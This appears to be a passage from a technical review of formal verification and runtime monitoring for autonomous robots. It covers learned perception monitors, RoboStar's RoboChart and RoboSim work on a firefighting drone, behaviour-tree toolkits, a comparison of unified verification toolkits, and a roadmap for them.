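Error rates from one environment are a poor guide to another if the conditions differ. Peper and colleagues test whether the rates still apply. They collect data in the new environment, record the true state alongside it, and work out which error rates are plausible in each grid cell. They then calculate how likely those rates are to lie within the original model's ranges.

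For the waypoint agent, this score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four datasets from familiar conditions. In ten datasets where the agent's waypoint estimates were biased, the score was zero and its success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent.

These cases were easy because the bias was at least 2.45 units, while the agent only had to come within 2 units of the waypoint to succeed. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments still fitted the model, but a team moving a robot to a similar building would face that kind of shift. They also used the median score across all the cells, so a robot whose camera fails only near the charger could get a good score and still never recharge.

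This check takes place before deployment and requires measuring the robot's true position. A monitor on the working robot usually lacks this measurement, but it can check whether conditions such as light, rain, wind and the quality of satellite reception match those of the tests. Suppose a light sensor detects darkness 95 per cent of the time and, when it does, the aircraft stays parked. By Watson and colleagues' figures, the chance of failure on a dark night would drop from 55.1 to about 2.8 per cent (0.05 × 0.551), close to the figure for a bright day. The aircraft would also have to stop promptly if darkness fell on the way, since the chance of failure is 32.3 per cent when only the second half of the journey is dark.

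Such a monitor cannot detect a condition that nobody thought to measure. If new taxiway markings confuse the network, the light sensor will still give a normal reading. The monitor also cannot detect the network's errors in permitted conditions, and even in good light TaxiNet got the heading wrong in almost 9 per cent of images.

Another kind of monitor checks the values of neurons inside the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues used rules describing neuron values that tend to accompany mistakes in TaxiNet, and rejected any image that matched a rule. About 82 per cent of the images passed. From their tables, TaxiNet's heading output was correct for 76 per cent of the images that passed and 42 per cent of those that failed, so the rules pick out harder images. But about two-thirds of the heading errors were on images that passed.

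After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts if ten in a row fail. In the model, each new image has the same 82 per cent chance of passing, so ten failures in a row are extremely unlikely (0.179¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸). In fog, however, an image taken a moment later will probably fail for the same reason. As in the calculation about five missed frames, it is a mistake to treat the failures as independent, although here the likely result is an unexpected stop instead of a collision.

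### An underwater vehicle that uses several methods

The pipe-inspection vehicle mentioned earlier comes from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes it as a low-cost BlueROV that follows a pipe or cable on the seabed while avoiding obstacles. Underwater, it has no GPS and limited communications, and currents push it around. It perceives its surroundings by sonar and receives new information slowly.

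The developers verified the sonar networks and also analysed aspects of the closed loop, because labelling a pipe correctly is of little use if the vehicle cannot stay near it. They checked their model of the vehicle in simulation and used runtime monitors during the mission.

They also ran reachability analysis during the mission, which narrows the range of currents it has to allow for. If the current could be up to 1 metre per second in either direction, an analysis before the dive has to allow for 10 metres of drift each way over 10 seconds, which would rule out working near any obstacle. If the vehicle estimates during the dive that the current is between 0.2 and 0.4 metres per second, the drift over the same period is between 2 and 4 metres in a known direction, and the vehicle can plan for it. The result depends on the estimate, so a sudden change in the current could invalidate it.

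An assurance case connects this evidence with plans for faults and battery management. The workshop report shows that a team can combine the methods on one vehicle, but it doesn't show how much safer the vehicle became because it gives no failure rates for it.

### Robots driven by large models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces the robot's movements directly. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks in 2026 takes an image or an instruction as input, and their networks are many thousands of times smaller. Closed-loop reachability is therefore far from being able to verify such a robot.

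The methods that treat the network as a black box are more promising. A table of error rates does not grow with the number of parameters, but it needs a short list of states and a correct answer for each. That may be possible for a narrow task, such as placing identical parts in a tray. It is much harder for "tidy the kitchen", where people may disagree about the correct answer.

Contracts with statistical testing work for a model of any size but require many trials. By the earlier approximation, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails at a task less than 1 per cent of the time, so 50 tasks would take about 15,000 trials. Vin and colleagues point out that even small changes, such as fine-tuning a learned component, can invalidate earlier analysis of a whole system. With separate contracts, the team would have to repeat only the tests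 that involve the model, but if one model controls the robot from camera to motor, nearly all the tests involve it.

Guards are the most practical option in 2026, because they check the robot's commands regardless of how the model produced them. A verified guard can limit the speed and force of an arm, or keep it out of the space where a person is standing, if the sensors locate that person correctly. It cannot check whether the robot has interpreted the instruction correctly, so it would not stop an arm from gently pouring bleach into a drinking glass if the movement stayed within the limits on speed, force and position.

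## What would a unified toolkit require, and how close are existing ones?

A unified toolkit would carry a requirement from its first statement through design, proof and testing to the running robot, and keep the results connected when something changes. Each tool described so far covers part of this process. We can compare them with the tests below, which use the inspection rover as an example.

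| Test | What the toolkit must do |
|---|---|
| One source | If an engineer raises the minimum charge from 10 to 15 per cent in one place, every model, proof, test and monitor uses the new figure |
| Sound links | When one tool uses another's result, a proof or automatic check shows that the result means the same in both |
| Traceability | An engineer can follow a requirement to the code that implements it, and a counterexample comes back as a route on the grid, with the requirement it breaks |
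| Mixed evidence | One argument combines a proof about the planner, a success rate for Vision and a monitor's log, and states the assumptions that connect them |
| Learned components | Vision has its own specification and evidence, and the claim about the whole rover uses them |
| Re-verification | After a change to the planner, the toolkit lists the results that no longer hold and repeats only those |
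| Ordinary users | A robotics engineer with no training in proof can state a requirement, run the check and understand a failure |

### RoboStar's languages

The fullest attempt at a unified toolkit for robots comes from RoboStar, a research centre at the University of York. Engineers draw diagrams or write restricted English, and a program called RoboTool generates mathematical models from them. *RoboStar technology* explains that these models are hidden from the engineers but can be used to prove properties, check that designs and simulations agree, and generate tests.

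The main design language is RoboChart. A RoboChart model has a "robotic platform", which lists what the robot's hardware can sense and do, and one or more controllers containing state machines. Transitions between states can have time limits and probabilities. RoboTool translates the model into CSP for the model checker FDR, and into the input language of PRISM. To represent timing, RoboTool uses a version of CSP in which a "tock" event marks each unit of time. Researchers have also written a simplified version of RoboChart's semantics for the proof assistant Isabelle.

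A second language, RoboSim, describes the same software as a repeating cycle of reading the sensors, computing, writing the outputs and waiting. *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023) reports that a RoboSim model can be generated automatically from a RoboChart model, and that refinement in CSP establishes its correctness. Refinement here means that the simulation does only what the design allows. If the design sends a drone home as soon as its battery is low, a simulation in which the drone first sprays water once more would fail the check.

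*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) connects these models to an assurance case. An engineer fills in a sentence template, and a generator turns the sentence into an assertion for FDR, PRISM or Isabelle. The result then goes into the assurance case as evidence. The team tried this on a robot that removes screws, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a mail-delivery robot and a high-voltage controller. The evidence can update automatically when the software changes, but if a requirement changes, someone has to restate it in the template language.

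Tools that share a modelling language may still analyse different behaviour. If two transitions are possible at once, FDR examines both, while a probabilistic model has to give each a probability or leave the choice open. Someone therefore has to show that the FDR, PRISM and Isabelle versions of a model agree, as with any other set of translations.

### The fire-fighting drone

RoboStar has applied several of its languages to a single large drone that patrols a building, finds fires with thermal and depth cameras, and sprays water on them. *Firefighting UAV* describes the drone's surroundings in controlled English. It assumes that the wind is below 8 metres per second, that it is not raining, and that the drone detects a fire whenever it is within half a metre of one. Writing these assumptions down makes them easy to challenge. The last one treats fire detection as perfect, so a proof that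 uses it does not show that the cameras work. The description also allows fires up to 18 metres high on a building that may be only 6 metres tall.

In *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues verified the function that decides when the drone must return to base. The function has one output, Proceed, and three inputs: whether the mission has started, whether the battery is above a threshold, and the latest bit from the radio link. The base station repeats a fixed pattern of bits, and a clock restarts each time the drone receives the whole pattern. If a wrong bit arrives after the clock has passed a time limit, Proceed becomes false and the drone turns back, though it may resume the mission if the link recovers. A low battery makes Proceed false until someone resets the drone.

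FDR confirmed five properties of this function. Three are general and took one line of restricted English each: the function never gets stuck, never runs forever without responding, and always responds in the same way to the same inputs. The other two, that it handles a low battery and a lost link correctly, took roughly 10 and 20 lines of handwritten CSP. RoboStar is meant to spare its users from writing CSP, but writing the properties that mattered most for this drone still took an expert.

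The check used one time limit and a two-bit pattern, true then false. Random noise would complete it about once every six bits, so a drone that used this pattern could mistake noise for a working link. A longer pattern would fix this, but FDR would have to check the function again.

The function runs on the CLEARSY Safety Platform, a small computer designed for safety-critical uses such as railways. It is written in B, a language with its own proof tools. Two different compilers turn the B code into two programs, and each of the platform's two processors runs both. If the results differ, the outputs switch off, which signals the drone to return to base. A power failure has the same effect. This protects against a faulty compiler or processor, but not against an error in the B code, which both programs would share.

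The team translated RoboSim into B by hand, and the published excerpts contain apparent mistakes. One line takes the cycle length from a constant named after a different model. The branch for a correct bit does not move to the next bit or restart the clock. As printed, the code would turn the drone back after the time limit even with a working link. The excerpts are abbreviated, so the full program may be correct. The team is developing a tool to automate the translation. As a further check, RoboTool generates sequences of events that the RoboSim model forbids, and a model checker confirms that the B code cannot perform them.

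The rest of the drone's software runs in ROS. *Trustworthy ROS Software Architecture for Autonomous Drones Missions* (Shaukat, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) uses design guidelines to divide the RoboChart model into ROS nodes, with ten for the flight planner, three for fire detection and two for spray aiming. RoboChart does not specify how ROS nodes should communicate, so the team chose actions for take-off and spraying, services for switching functions on and off, and topics for sensor data. These choices are sensible, but following guidelines does not prove that the ten planner nodes together behave like the single planner in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe automatic generation of ROS code and integration tests as work in progress.

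### A neural network inside RoboChart

*Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends RoboChart so that a neural network can replace a controller. Each unit of the network becomes a small process that receives numbers, calculates and passes on the result, so the network can appear in the same mathematical model as the state machines around it. The model also includes the conversion between physical measurements and the network's scaled inputs, which Vehicle handles too.

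The network's specification is an ordinary controller, and the network conforms if its output always stays within a tolerance ε of that controller's. To check this, the team divides the range of each input into intervals and uses the network verifier Marabou to search each combination of intervals for a violation. Suppose the ordinary controller outputs its input, x. Between x = 0.50 and x = 0.51, with ε = 0.085, the network passes if its output stays between 0.425 and 0.585. These limits are slightly stricter than necessary so that one pair works for the whole interval. The method requires a controller whose output rises steadily with its inputs.

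The worked example is a controller for a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. Its network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output unit. The team divided each input into 100 intervals and established a tolerance of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering every combination of intervals takes 10,000 checks, and with five inputs it would take 10 billion.

To show that the Segway stays upright, engineers would still have to prove that the original controller works when its output is wrong by up to 8.5 per cent of the scale. The method also requires a conventional controller to compare with, so it suits a network that imitates one. It cannot specify the drone's fire detector, because no conventional program defines what a fire looks like. Some steps between Isabelle and the other tools were still manual.

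### CONVINCE and other toolkits for decisions

The European project CONVINCE concentrates on how a robot decides what to do next. Its robots follow a behaviour tree, a diagram that sets out which actions to try, in what order, and what to do if one fails. Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021) had already combined some of the same ideas in *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors*. They built behaviour trees whose actions were small state machines, added monitors that warned the user of violations, and tested the result on a real robot. Two members of that team later worked on CONVINCE.

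*Towards a Verifiable Toolchain for Robotics* (Street, Warsame and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's aim as a toolchain for designing and deploying fully verified decision software, including backup plans for unexpected situations. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists three real-world scenarios for validating the project's results, one of them a robot vacuum cleaner. In *A pipeline for Robot Deliberation from the CONVINCE toolbox*, Morelli and Henkel (2025) offered a four-hour workshop where up to 20 people could run the project's planning, verification and monitoring tools.

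The project's verification tool, AS2FM, combines the robot's behaviour tree with state-machine models of its ROS 2 nodes and surroundings. It translates them into a common format for statistical model checking, which simulates many random runs and estimates how often a property holds. By a standard bound, estimating that probability to within 1 percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 runs

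however many states the model has. This avoids state explosion. But if none of those runs fails, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 6,000, and the result applies only to the model.

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a more compact tool. One file contains the behaviour tree and its temporal-logic specifications. The tool uses a model checker to check the tree against the specifications, then generates Python or Haskell code, and it can connect the Python version to ROS. The team has used the tool on several robots, and it also supports trees that contain neural networks. A behaviour tree describes decisions, so motion and perception still need other tools.

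ARIA, a British government research agency, launched a more ambitious programme in 2024 called Safeguarded AI. In its original plan, people would write a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification. AI would then produce a controller and a proof certificate, and a small verifier would accept the controller only if the certificate was valid. This would remove the AI from the trusted base, but not the model of the world. The comparison below omits the plan because it describes a toolkit to be built.

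### How the toolkits compare

In this table, "shown" means the developers demonstrated the feature on at least one example. "Partly" means something important was missing or done by hand, and "claimed" means the developers describe the feature or aim for it. A dash means the cited work neither demonstrates nor claims the feature.

| Toolkit | One source | Sound links | Traceability | Mixed evidence | Learned components | Re-verification | Ordinary users |
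|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboStar | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| CONVINCE | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | Claimed |
| BehaVerify | Shown | – | – | – | Claimed | – | – |
| NASA's chain for the inspection rover | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| Contracts with Vanda | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| VeriPhy | Shown | Shown | Partly | – | Partly | – | – |
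| HAMR | Shown | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| Vehicle | Shown | Partly | Partly | – | Shown | Partly | – |
| ScenicProver | – | Partly | – | Shown | Claimed | – | – |

RoboStar is the only toolkit with at least partial support in every column, but it does not fully pass any test. The narrower tools do better on individual tests because they cover less. For example, VeriPhy can prove nearly all its links because it protects a single controller.

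Some toolkits also meet the requirements only in simple cases. Vehicle handles small networks that receive measurements, and ScenicProver's example modelled a camera as random noise. None of the toolkits includes a real camera network whose specification supports the claim about the whole robot.

### Repeating only what a change affects

None of the toolkits fully passes the re-verification test, although robots change constantly. Contracts can limit the re-verification needed after a change. In the earlier three-part chain, the localiser guaranteed a position error of at most 0.3 metres and the planner tolerated 0.5. If a new localiser guarantees 0.4 metres, the team has to verify it and confirm that 0.4 is below 0.5. The existing proofs about the planner and controller still hold.

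To do this automatically, a toolkit has to record everything each result depends on, including the model, the specification, the assumptions and the tool versions. After a change, it can use these records to find the results that need repeating. Software build tools already use this method to avoid recompiling unchanged files. Vehicle records a fingerprint of the network, which is a small part of what is needed. Yan and colleagues' automatic updates save labour by rerunning checks, but they don't identify which earlier results are still valid.

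The records can be wrong if a contract omits something a proof depends on. Suppose the new localiser is accurate to 0.4 metres but takes longer to report a position. The rover keeps moving before the planner reads that position, so the error can exceed the planner's limit. If the contract does not mention delay, the toolkit will wrongly report that the planner's proof still applies to the rover.

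Test results are harder to reuse than proofs when a system changes. A thousand drives with the old localiser may not apply to a rover with a new one, because changing one component can alter how the others behave. Retraining a network can therefore require especially extensive retesting. If a team had supported a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 failure-free trials, it would need another 3,000 after each retraining, unless it could justify relying on some of the earlier results.

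### One language or linked tools?

Developers disagree about whether to build such a toolkit around one language or to link existing tools. The best argument for one language is that it removes the translations between notations, where errors enter. The slips in the drone's B code arose because people copied a design from one notation into another. A tested translator would not make a new slip each time. A common language also lets engineers check a simulation against the design, which is much harder if someone wrote the simulation separately.

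The best argument for linked tools is that most robots have already been built. The debris-grasping team began verification when its software was almost complete, so it could not have started from a RoboChart model without redoing much of the design. Luckcuck and colleagues also point out that ROS is modular, so engineers can choose a different method for each node. A single language has to be extended whenever robots gain new capabilities, and its users depend on one group to do this. In 2022, according to Luckcuck and colleagues, RoboTool could generate C++ but could not yet deploy it automatically in ROS.

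The two approaches overlap in practice. RoboStar relies on FDR, PRISM, Isabelle and Marabou, which other groups developed, and HAMR accepts designs in either AADL or SysML. They still differ on whether a model of the whole robot or contracts between its components should hold the parts together. A single model is more attractive for a small new safety function, such as the drone's, because a team can design everything around it. Contracts are more realistic for an existing robot with cameras and a large body of ROS code.

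### Could AI write the links?

One advantage of a common language is that it needs far fewer translators than linking tools directly. If AI makes translators easy to write, this advantage matters much less. But a translator has to be consistently right, because a subtle mistake can turn a correct proof into a false assurance.

In a research plan, Beg and colleagues propose representing specifications, programs and proofs as graphs. A language model would suggest which parts correspond, such as "battery" in one model and "charge" in another, and a conventional algorithm would reject matches that do not fit the structure of the graphs. This would catch many errors, but it could miss a difference in units, because the structures could match even if one tool measures charge as a percentage and the other in ampere-hours. The team has not yet built the system.

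The right check depends on what the model is translated into. When a tool turns a model into code, the main danger is that the code does something the model forbids. The forbidden sequences in the drone study test for this. When a tool turns a model into input for a verifier, the danger is that the translation leaves out something the robot can do. Forbidden sequences would not reveal this, so engineers would need to confirm that the translated model also allows sequences that the original allows.

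They can also plant known faults in the original model and check whether the second tool finds them. If it finds 30 out of 30, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the translation hides fewer than 10 per cent of faults of that kind. This evidence is useful for comparing translators but too weak for a critical system.

A proof would be stronger. The AI could supply a table with each translation, matching states of the original model with states of the new one. A small program would check that the starting states match and that every step in the original has a matching step in the translation. If both checks pass, the translation has not left out any behaviour. The AI doesn't need to be reliable, because the program rejects a bad table. Alternatively, the AI could write a translator and prove it correct once for all models.

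Both methods need an exact definition of each language. If a company kept the meaning of its models secret, neither method could be used on them, however capable the AI. Easy translation weakens the case for making every engineer use the same language, but it makes precise, published definitions more important. It doesn't help with validation.

### How long might it take?

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a June 2026 workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and others, includes "a practical toolkit for linking heterogeneous verification artefacts" among its technical goals. Its timetable puts shared case studies, common terminology and templates for evidence within 10 years. It puts languages for component contracts, automatic generation of monitors, and tools that work together 10 to 20 years away, and broad acceptance by regulators more than 20 years away.

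The roadmap came from a workshop in June 2024, where three groups filled in blank charts. The report describes its list of deliverables as a starting point for research projects and gives no probabilities for the dates. It mentions large language models as an environmental concern but does not discuss whether they could speed up the work.

Some items on the roadmap already exist in a limited form. Vanda, HAMR and Ogma generate monitors, and ScenicProver has contracts with probabilities. The roadmap's goals are broader, and include monitors for systems that change while they run and contracts that capture the uncertainty of autonomous systems. Even so, given these existing tools, the first useful versions seem likely to arrive in less than 10 years.

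Progress in AI since the workshop also makes working prototypes that link several tools seem likely within a few years. AI tools have written the network verifier Vibecheck, contracts for the infant incubator and the proofs for ScenicProver's drone, and much of the work of making tools compatible is writing translators, contracts and proofs.

The estimate is more plausible for a toolkit that companies can rely on and regulators accept. Developers still have to agree on what their languages mean and keep the tools working for decades. They also have to collect evidence that contracts for cameras and other sensors are true, which requires physical trials. A convincing sign of progress would be engineers applying a toolkit they did not build to an existing ROS robot, changing one requirement, and getting a correct list of everything they need to verify again.
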